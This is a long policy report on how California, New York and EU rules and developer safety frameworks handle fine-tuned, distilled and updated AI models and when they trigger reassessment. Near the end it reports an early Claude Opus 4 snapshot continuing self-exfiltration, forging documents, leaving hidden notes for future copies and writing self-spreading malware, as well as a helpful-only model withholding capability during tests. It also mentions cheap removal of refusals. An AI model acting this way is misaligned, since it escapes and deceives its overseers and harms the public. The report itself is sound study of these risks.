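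Under the bill, a fine-tuner that crossed both limits became the developer of a new covered model and needed its own protocol, tests, audits and statements. A fine-tuner below the limits had no duties. The hospital supplier from the earlier example could have fine-tuned even a covered model on its discharge letters without testing the result.

The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability to someone in exchange for access to the model, so the original developer could not have passed its liability to such a customer. Under the EU rules, by contrast, contracts are one of the main ways to divide responsibility for small modifications. California's approach would have protected small companies from taking on the developer's liability by contract, but it would also have left the developer with fewer ways to control what they did.

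The Attorney General could seek penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could be up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, or about $10 million for the smallest covered model. The Attorney General could also seek damages.

### How the threshold changed

The first versions of the bill set no limit on how much a model could be changed and still count as a derivative of the original. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) points out that, under the May text, a company could keep altering another developer's model indefinitely without becoming liable for it. A derivative was any modified or unmodified copy, and only an "entirely independently trained" model was excluded. A company could therefore have doubled the original's training compute and still left the first developer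 responsible.

| Version in 2024 | When fine-tuning ended the original developer's responsibility |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Never |
| 5 June | Above 25% of the original's training compute |
| 20 June | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more |
| Final text, August | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more, if it also cost more than $10 million |

The California Legislature's June 5 draft of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) introduced the 25% rule. If the original model had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a company adding 4 × 10^25 (20%) would have left responsibility with the original developer, but at 6 × 10^25 (30%) its model would no longer have been a derivative. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had suggested a similar change, welcomed this one in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The reasoning was that whoever did most of the work should bear the consequences. Under the earlier wording, a developer that released its weights could have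 become liable for unrelated models that others built on top of its own.

A percentage threshold is useful only if the fine-tuner knows the original model's training compute. The June 5 draft therefore required developers to give fine-tuners enough information to work out whether they had exceeded the threshold. The EU solved this problem with a fallback threshold that applies when the original model's training compute is unknown.

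Two weeks later, the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The earlier draft had exempted derivatives from most duties, even if they belonged to the original model's developer. A developer could therefore have trained a model, copied it onto different machines and argued that the copy was exempt. The new draft closed this loophole by making the developer responsible for both the model and its derivatives.

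The committee was not convinced that its own threshold worked. It doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a model after someone else had added nearly a third of the original compute. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee estimated that these examples contain roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of the training data. Fine-tuning could therefore change a model's behaviour long before anyone but the original developer became responsible for it.

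The committee responded by letting a regulator update the compute thresholds from 2027. That would have helped if evidence had shown that, say, 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning usually added dangerous skills. It could not have solved the problem of fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, because a threshold low enough to cover it would have made almost everyone who fine-tuned a covered model a regulated developer.

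The August amendments ruled that out by adding the $10 million minimum, which no agency could lower. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, presents the minimum as protection for open-source developers. The amendments also specified that a fine-tuner was covered only if it used the whole threshold amount itself. Someone downloading an open model often can't tell how much fine-tuning it has already had, so counting earlier fine-tuning toward the threshold would have been unfair to the last person in the chain.

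But not adding up the compute creates a different problem. Suppose five unconnected companies each add 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that took 10^26 to train. Together they match the original training compute, but none crosses the threshold, so the original developer remains responsible for the result. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from coordinating their runs to evade the rule, which is plausible but doesn't address companies that act independently.

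### Fixed and relative thresholds

The change from 25% to 3 × 10^25 FLOP made little difference for the smallest covered models and a large one for bigger models.

| Original's training compute | 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a share of it | Compute needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 30% | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 25% | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3% | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0.3% | 2.5 × 10^27 |

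For any original model trained with more than 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the fixed threshold transferred responsibility at a lower amount of added compute than the percentage would have. The EU's one-third rule also scales with the original model's compute, so a company could add over 3 × 10^26 FLOP to a 10^27 FLOP model before reaching it. That is more than three times the compute threshold SB 1047 set for a covered model.

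A fixed threshold is easier to apply, because the fine-tuner needs only its own records. It also prevents someone from doing a huge amount of training without acquiring any duties because the original model's training was even larger. Its weakness is that, as models grow, the fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the original training. Adding 30% to a model's training may well make its risks hard for the original developer to foresee. Adding 0.3% might change little, particularly if the new data resemble what the model has already learned, but the fine-tuner would still have had to take full responsibility for a model that was almost entirely someone else's work.

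A relative threshold measures the fine-tuner's share of the work, so it is better suited to deciding whose model it is than whether the model has become dangerous. If a certain amount of training on biology data teaches a useful skill, there is no obvious reason to allow the fine-tuner ten times as much when the original model is ten times larger.

The dollar limits complicated the comparison. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, training with 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million and fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs $30 million, so the compute limit determines when the fine-tuner becomes responsible. If compute becomes three times cheaper, the same fine-tuning costs $10 million. At even lower compute prices, the fine-tuner reaches the compute limit before spending $10 million, but becomes responsible only after spending that amount.

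The rule then becomes partly relative again. A model must cost $100 million to be covered, so $10 million is a tenth of the cost of the smallest covered model, however cheap compute becomes. Compute was already getting cheaper. Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned a rough estimate that 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. At $70 million per 10^26 FLOP, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to be covered, and 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have been about 21% of that.

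Removing a model's refusals would not have triggered any of these versions. The EU rules don't settle who is responsible for changes below the threshold, but SB 1047 would have required the original developer to consider such changes before release.

### The dispute over open weights

That duty was the main reason developers of open-weight models objected. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, wrote to the bill's author in August 2024. She argued that companies would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. Smaller companies would then lose access to technology they could not afford to build. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every use.

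Mozilla, joined by EleutherAI and Hugging Face, asked the legislature to spread risk management across the development process, based on what was technically feasible and how each stage affected users. This approach suits ordinary product risks better than the harms in SB 1047, because few fine-tuners could test for those harms.

Some of the opposition rested on misreadings. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of training costs, which Brookings attributes to a misunderstanding of how the bill defined a developer. Critics also commonly claimed that developers would need a "kill switch" for models they had already published. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected this in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) and again in his reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding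 California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), saying that developers did not have to be able to shut down a model once it had left their possession. An amendment in June had clarified this for derivatives, but the wording for the covered model itself remained ambiguous until the final text.

Wiener was right that a developer would have no duty to shut down someone else's copy of a model, but that didn't answer the objection about liability. The developer could still be liable for having published the weights.

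Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another sponsor, said in *Setting the Record Straight* that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model became responsible for its safety. This summary left out the compute condition, and the rule applied only to the rare fine-tuner with a very large budget. The modification that most worried open-weight developers, removing a model's safeguards, costs almost nothing. Brookings cites a case in which people did this in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

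MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Wiener said developers were not responsible if someone turned an open model into what was effectively a different one. The bill measured only the size of the fine-tuning run, not whether the result was effectively a different model.

Calvin's stronger reply was that the August amendments limited "critical harm" to harm that the developer's own conduct had caused or materially enabled. If an attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous model without the developer's weights, the developer would not be liable. According to the bill's summary, judges often ask this question of whether the harm would have happened anyway.

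This narrowed the developer's exposure a lot. The bill also didn't count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but information from other covered models and their derivatives didn't qualify for this exception. A developer therefore couldn't defend its model's bioweapons advice by pointing out that a rival's covered model gave the same advice. This limit partly avoids the weakness of comparing each new open-weight model only with those already available.

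SB 1047 would not have banned open weights, but it could have stopped some releases. A jury might well have found it unreasonable to publish a model that could help someone cause mass casualties once its refusals were removed, if the same help was not available elsewhere. Brookings accepts this but notes that existing negligence law may already require similar care. A developer that had made and tested a worst-case fine-tuned version of its model, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, would have been in a much better position to defend its release than one that had tested only the model's refusals.

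Zvi argued that ending a developer's responsibility after any fine-tuning would amount to having no rules for open models, because their safety measures are so easy to undo. Under such a rule, a malicious user could release the developer from responsibility by making a change the developer should have expected. That argument is convincing when fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, but weaker when new abilities come from years of later research or from data the original developer never had. The "reasonable care" standard could have separated these cases, but only after a court had considered one.

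Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous. Distilled models are a good example of this problem. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

### SB 53 and "substantially modified" versions

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The group's recommendations shaped SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. The law relies mainly on transparency. It has no separate category for derivative models and does not make the original developer responsible for each version others produce.

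SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with no minimum cost. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. For example, if a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 crosses the threshold, although neither stage would alone. Under SB 1047, it was unclear whether later training on a model below 10^26 FLOP counted toward the threshold.

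The law is less clear when the two stages belong to different companies. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25, the combined total exceeds the threshold of 10^26. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The second company has used only a fifth of that amount itself, so it probably does not become a frontier developer. That would leave nobody clearly responsible under the law for a model above the threshold.

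A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates) must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

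In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier draft of SB 53 as requiring a transparency report for each released model. Under the final wording, developers do not need to write a new report for every minor update, but whether an update requires one depends on the meaning of "substantially modified", which SB 53 does not define.

Large frontier developers are legally required to set their own criterion for when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, and to publish it in a safety framework. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its framework, so the criterion has some force.

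How a company defines this trigger matters more than the requirement to have one. If a company defined substantial modification as a rise in benchmark scores, a 4-bit copy that refuses far fewer requests would not need a new report. The company could also count any significant change in refusals or propensities, which would fit the evidence better. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish such a framework, so outsiders may not learn what criterion they use.

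A new transparency report may also not contain a new assessment. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the assessments they make under their frameworks, but it does not prescribe tests for a modified version. If the framework lets a new version rely on old results, the report can summarise those, and readers might at least notice that they are old.

### Distilled models in New York's RAISE Act

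The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with an explicit rule for distillation. That version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million, even if its training used fewer than 10^26 operations.

At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the ordinary compute threshold. The rule therefore accounted for the fact that a student can be much more capable than its own training compute suggests, but it would not have covered cheap distillation. Training DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1 student for one pass over the 8 billion tokens estimated earlier takes about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or around $3,400 at that price.

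The definition of distillation also included a capability test: it covered techniques that use a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A smaller model with 90% of the larger one's scores might qualify, while one with 40% probably would not. Similar capability is a reasonable guide to risk, but a developer would have to test the smaller model to be sure whether the rule applied.

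The duties applied only to large developers, meaning those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on distilling someone else's model would have produced a frontier model but had none of these duties. In practice, the rule mainly covered the smaller models that leading companies distilled from their own large ones. Before deploying one of these models, a company would have needed a safety protocol and appropriate safeguards, and it could not have deployed the model if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable.

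New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it along the lines of SB 53. SB 53's approach leaves a gap for distillation. It counts compute spent on modifying an earlier model, but training a separate student model on a teacher's answers does not modify the teacher. A law that counts compute this way would not cover most student models unless it also had a separate rule for them, like New York's original $5 million clause.

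### The rules compared

| Rule | Test | Threshold | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, draft of 5 June 2024 | Fine-tuning compute as a share of the original's | More than 25% | The fine-tuner above it, the original developer below it |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Compute and cost of fine-tuning | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million | The fine-tuner if it meets both conditions, otherwise mainly the original developer |
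| SB 53, definition of a frontier model | Total training compute, including later modifications by the developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | The frontier developer |
| SB 53, new transparency report | Whether the version is "substantially modified" | None in the law, though large developers must publish their own criteria | The frontier developer that deploys it |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, distilled models | Distillation from a frontier model, with similar capabilities | Compute cost above $5 million | The developer of the student, if it has spent over $100 million on frontier models |
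| EU rule for downstream modifiers | Significant change, estimated from compute | More than a third of the original's compute | The modifier above it, unsettled below it |

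## What makes developers repeat an assessment

The EU code and California's SB 53 both largely let developers decide which changes to a model call for a new assessment. Developers write their reassessment triggers into safety frameworks, which explain how they test for and respond to catastrophic risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a framework.

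Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have quite different triggers for repeating an assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* date from 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was working on a new version. In September the company was still using the 2025 framework to rate its model Astra.

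### What the triggers measure

| What the trigger measures | Developer | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Time elapsed | Anthropic | A Risk Report "every 3-6 months" |
| Capability, judged against all models already analysed | Anthropic | "significantly more capable" |
| Risk from models in internal use | Anthropic | Risks that "significantly exceed" those already analysed |
| Completed post-training | Google | A check "upon the completion of a post-training run" |
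| New abilities and benchmark results | Google | "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" |
| Deployment | Google | Before the "first external deployment" of a new model |
| Deployment | OpenAI | "during each covered deployment" |
| Growth in effective compute | Anthropic, until February 2026 | "4× Effective Compute" |
| Accumulated post-training gains | Anthropic, until February 2026 | "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements" |

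Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it offers to the public and any internal model it considers much riskier than those in earlier reports. A new release doesn't need its own Risk Report, but if Anthropic decides the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis at release. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the risks significantly exceed those it has analysed before.

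Anthropic makes this comparison with its whole range of models, so a large change to one of them may not require a new assessment. Suppose it gave a mid-sized model so much reinforcement learning that the model became almost as capable as the company's best. The mid-sized model's old test results would be nearly useless, but Anthropic would not have to do a separate analysis, because it had already analysed a more capable model. That is fairly reasonable for capability, since the more capable model is already in use, but less so for safeguards and propensities, which can differ between the two.

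The condition for released models also concerns only capability, while the condition for internal models concerns risk. An update that was more deceptive but no more capable would therefore not trigger a separate analysis on release, though it might trigger one if Anthropic's staff also used the model.

Before Google first releases a new frontier model, it carries out a "critical capability assessment", which tests how close the model is to the capability levels that Google considers dangerous. After later post-training runs, it does a less intensive check on various checkpoints, looking at factors such as the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. It may add light versions of the dangerous-capability tests. Google does a full reassessment before releasing a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, and Google believes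 that the improvement could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the risk.

The second condition closely resembles the EU code's rule for updating a Model Report. Google also uses the term "substantial modification", which resembles SB 53's wording. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document.

Google measures each new version against "the last checkpoint subject to a critical capability assessment", so small gains from successive updates add up. But its conditions for a new assessment don't include weaker refusals. Under those conditions, Kadadekar's compressed Llama model, which answered better but refused far less, would need a new capability assessment only if the better answers counted as a material improvement. Google evaluates safeguards in a separate step, for models that have reached one of its capability levels.

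OpenAI measures its models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement "during each covered deployment", and also tests models during development. How often it repeats these tests therefore depends largely on which deployments count as covered. OpenAI wants to combine "scalable" evaluations, which can keep up with frequent releases, with occasional deeper studies to check that the scalable ones still work. The deeper studies are useful because a quick test can stop tracking the danger it was meant to measure, and a developer that ran only quick tests wouldn't notice.

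### Effective compute and the fourfold rule

Anthropic's earlier trigger was more mechanical. Its October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

Effective compute adjusts the amount of training compute for better methods:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

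A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency lets developers reach the same performance with a third of the compute. Suppose a developer trained its last assessed model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the next with 3 × 10^25, using methods three times as efficient. Training compute has grown by a factor of 1.5, but effective compute has grown by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP using the old methods. The increase in effective compute is enough to pass the fourfold trigger, but the increase in training compute alone would not be.

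A trigger based on growth in effective compute automatically prompts more frequent assessments when progress speeds up. In its current policy, Anthropic illustrates a year of ordinary progress with three times the compute and three times the efficiency, or a ninefold increase in effective compute. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If progress doubled in Anthropic's sense, so that one year brought two years' worth, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and a fourfold increase would take less than four months.

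The other half of the rule covered gains that the compute figure might not reflect, such as those from the low-compute fine-tuning methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed.

The post-training limit was originally three months. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that some had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason in writing before it answered. The company concluded that a three-month cycle led its teams to test often instead of testing well, and extended the limit to six months. The missing techniques matter much more than the delay, because they can lead testers to underestimate a model's abilities, and that underestimate can carry over to later versions.

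By February 2026, the difficulty was interpreting the results rather than scheduling the assessments. Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy, replacing the fourfold rule with regular Risk Reports and separate analyses of models that are "significantly more capable".

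Anthropic said the main reason for the rewrite was that one company can't keep the overall risk low if its competitors don't take similar precautions, so it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It also found that specifying lists of controls for future models was too rigid, though neither reason has much to do with the fourfold rule.

A more likely problem with that rule is that effective compute has no single value, because the gain from a new method depends on the task used to measure it. InstructGPT's fine-tuning, for example, greatly improved instruction following but didn't help with many other language tasks. A developer can average the gain over many tasks, but the average may poorly predict the gain in one dangerous skill. Reasoning models have further weakened the relationship between compute and capability. OpenAI gave this as a reason for its 2025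 revision, saying that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm".

Even so, a numerical threshold is easier to plan for than a judgement. A developer can estimate the growth in effective compute before a training run begins and book the evaluators. It can't know at that point whether it will find the finished model "significantly more capable".

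### Distilled, quantized and updated versions

Anthropic's policy has no separate rule for distilled or quantized versions. It mentions distillation only as a form of attack, in which an outsider uses a model's answers to train a copy. The next Risk Report must still cover a distilled model that Anthropic offers to the public, and a quantized one if it counts as a separate model. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify the grouping. A small distilled model could therefore share an analysis with the larger model it was trained to imitate, which makes sense for dangerous capabilities if the small model is clearly weaker. The grouping would be harder to justify for refusals, which distillation often weakens.

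Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows how such grouping can work. Its analysis of misalignment covers models other than Mythos 5 and "Model 2" in a separate section. It also relies on evidence from earlier Anthropic models, claiming that experience with them makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This evidence is legitimate but weaker for a model whose training differed a lot from its predecessors'.

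Google treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from "the same foundational training run". This covers quantized copies and updates made by further post-training. Google promises additional testing for new versions, but the check it describes is for gains in capability, which quantization rarely brings. An exception would be a model that regained knowledge removed by unlearning when its weights were rounded to 4 bits, and a general benchmark might well miss this.

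Distilled models are harder to classify. A student model with its own large training run could be a new model under this definition. But Google's framework covers models whose general abilities come near or exceed those of its other models, and a small student may be much less capable. For models outside the frontier, Google says only that it "may" run the less extensive check. A distilled model could therefore get less scrutiny than a minor update to its teacher. This is a sensible way to save effort if the student is weak, but the developer needs some test results to know whether it is.

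OpenAI's framework requires its tests for a distilled or slightly updated model if the model's deployment counts as covered. OpenAI's argument for scalable evaluations applies most directly to these models, because they are cheap to produce and can appear often. A model whose weights are published needs a worst-case test like the one for gpt-oss.

None of the triggers in the table covers what customers do with open weights. If the hospital supplier fine-tunes a downloaded model on discharge letters, that doesn't trigger a test of the result under the original developer's framework.

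### Safety margins between assessments

A model can pass an assessment and become dangerous before the next one, so a developer can set a warning threshold below the danger level. If a score of 60 on some test marks the danger level, and updates between assessments might add 15 points, a score above 45 should already lead to stronger safeguards or an earlier retest.

Google calls such early markers "alert thresholds". It sets them slightly below each of its "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A model that crosses an alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so Google examines it more closely and prepares a response. In 2026 Google also introduced "tracked capability levels". Unlike alert thresholds, these mark a smaller but still significant harm that needs its own safeguards.

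Anthropic's original policy called for a margin large enough that a model should still be below the threshold if its effective compute grew sixfold after a test. A developer that kept this margin and retested after every fourfold increase would have a factor of 1.5 to spare at each new test, which could cover better prompting or other unforeseen improvements.

The size of the buffer was hard to justify. In the same review of its first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer, and had used rough predictions instead. It thought the danger was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. The October 2024 version replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be.

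The assumption that models improve smoothly may be wrong, and the August 2026 Risk Report lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among its limitations. If an ability can appear abruptly, a model might be far below the threshold at one test and above it at the next, and no buffer of a plausible size would give much warning. In that case, testing more often helps more than enlarging the buffer.

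The margin also has to match the pace of progress. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer would last nearly ten months, longer than the six months that Anthropic now allows between Risk Reports. If the pace doubled in Anthropic's sense, the same buffer would last less than five months and could run out before the next report. OpenAI's framework includes an even faster scenario in its "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, where a model could produce a generation's worth of improvement in about four weeks. Six generations could then pass between two reports six months apart.

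Anthropic's separate analyses would probably catch some of this, since models improving at that rate should soon count as "significantly more capable". Google deals with the problem more directly by allowing itself to test more often, or to move its alert thresholds, if faster progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. But it can also move a threshold after a model has crossed it, if it concludes the model is still far from the critical level. This is sometimes right, because many tests become too easy for newer models before those models are dangerous. It also lets the company respond to an alert by making its alerts less sensitive, so it should at least record why.

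OpenAI has two levels in each area, "High" and "Critical". When a model reaches High, that can be a warning that it may also reach Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, based at least partly on further tests of the same model.

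All these margins concern capability. They don't help much with refusals, which a short fine-tune can remove all at once.

### Who decides that a change is large enough

Most current triggers depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "material", and the developer decides what they mean. There are good reasons to allow this discretion. Full assessments take weeks, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a short fixed deadline can make the tests worse. Fixed measures can also be poor guides to risk, as the EU's compute threshold shows. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, it similarly argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

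The objection is that the developer decides whether to exempt itself from reassessment. A reassessment costs money, may delay a release and could reveal a problem that requires expensive safeguards, so even honest decision-makers may find it easier to believe that the latest update is minor.

Outside reviewers have raised versions of this objection. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, found it clearly better than the old framework but underspecified. OpenAI didn't state how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the reviewer thought the framework wasn't "much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, found that the framework made it clearer when Google reassesses new versions, but that Google still relied on internal judgement with limited external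 accountability. Google didn't explain when outside experts would take part, what information they would get, or who inside the company could block a release.

Such judgements leave much room for interpretation, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to help double the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two statements the company made in November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave its uncertain view that the model had not met the threshold. In a securities filing dated the next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

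The difference could still affect whether anyone outside Anthropic checks the work. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if two conditions are met: it has concluded that a model covered by the report crosses this threshold, and the public version omits important information. Anthropic judges the first condition, and its own executives or oversight bodies judge the second. A finding about future models would apparently not make Mythos 5.2 meet the first condition. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request a review. This is a useful safeguard, but it depends on the trust knowing there is something to question.

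Under Anthropic's current policy, triggering a reassessment leads less directly to a pause than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Now Anthropic usually publishes an argument about whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. It can still pause, and it has committed to delays in some situations that depend on its competitors.

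Fixed rules also make violations easier to establish. Because its policy contained a number, Anthropic could report that it had missed the 2024 deadline by three days. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to reassess models that were "significantly more capable". Anthropic plans roughly annual third-party reviews, but these check whether it followed its procedures, not the substance of its decisions. A reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time without asking whether an update between reports should have had its own analysis.

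A developer could combine the two approaches by keeping a fixed limit, such as six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first, and using its judgement only to test sooner. Anthropic already does part of this with its calendar. Google could add something similar with little extra work by publishing the results of the checks it runs after post-training, including those that lead to no further assessment. Outsiders could then see how much a model had changed since its last full assessment and argue about whether Google was right to call the change immaterial.

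## Which checkpoint developers test and which they release

Developers often test several checkpoints while training continues, so some of the evidence behind a release comes from weights that no customer will use. A reassessment trigger compares a new version with the last one the developer assessed, as if every test in that assessment had used the same weights. Even before the first release, the developer has to decide whether results from earlier checkpoints still hold.

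### Why the weights differ

Some tests are too slow to repeat on every checkpoint. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and biosecurity experts spent another three days questioning the models.

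Outside evaluators also have to start before the developer has finished. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to each of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, half of what the EU code gives as appropriate for most evaluations. Releases also follow each other quickly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, points out that this model came only six weeks after Opus 4.7, so a company that stopped training during every test would lose much of its development time.

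The other reason is that early testing is meant to change the model. If a developer finds a fault and fixes it, the released weights differ from the ones it tested. Waiting for the final weights would avoid the mismatch but leave no time for fixes. Anthropic found, for example, that once Opus 4 believed it had escaped from the company's servers, it generally continued the escape. The company added training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present at release. Anthropic accepted this because the model rarely started such attempts and the company trusted its security to stop them.

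### What each version can show

| Version | What a test of it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | How abilities develop during training, and which faults need fixing | Later training can add abilities and change behaviour |
| Version trained without refusals | What the model can do for someone who gets past its refusals | No evidence about the release's safeguards |
| Near-final candidate | Abilities, refusals and propensities close to those of the release | A small last change can still affect refusals |
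| Released weights | The behaviour of the model that customers get | Little time to fix what the test finds |

Developers call a version trained without refusals "helpful-only". Using one in capability tests prevents the common mistake of counting a refusal as a failure. Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, as well as several with ordinary safety training.

A helpful-only version does not give a reliable upper bound on a model's capabilities. On one long virology task, the final models with ordinary safety training scored higher than the helpful-only ones. On another test, the helpful-only Opus 4 planned to leave out details for safety reasons in about 2% of the reasoning transcripts that Anthropic reviewed. A developer should therefore run the important capability tests on both versions and use the higher score.

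Anthropic did something similar across its snapshots. Some were better at weapons-related tests and others at hacking or autonomous work, so the company gave its decision-makers all the scores. For a second virology task, it published the best score from any snapshot. This tends to overstate the model's ability, which is the safer error when the ability is dangerous. If five snapshots are equally capable and chance variation in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average.

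The same approach doesn't work for refusals, which developers need to test on the final weights. The best score would be the least cautious one to use, and the worst may not be informative if it comes from a fault the developer has since repaired.

Whether an earlier snapshot is good enough for a capability test depends on how close the result is to the danger level. In the bioweapons trial, people without a model scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each score with a model by the score without one and considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable. The ratio was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model. But to exceed 2.8, the released model would have had to raise the average score from 42% to about 70%, well above what Opus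 4 achieved, which seems very unlikely. Opus 4 would have needed only seven more points to pass the limit. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger protections, so it released the model with them.

### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, to test an early snapshot of Opus 4 for sabotage. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading malware, although Apollo thought none of this would have worked in practice. It advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

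Anthropic had seen much the same in its own tests. It thought the main cause was that early snapshots obeyed almost any system prompt. When told it was a shopping assistant for illegal markets, the model placed simulated orders for fentanyl and stolen identities, and looked for weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. Restoring the dataset was not enough, and the company had to change its safety training in several other ways.

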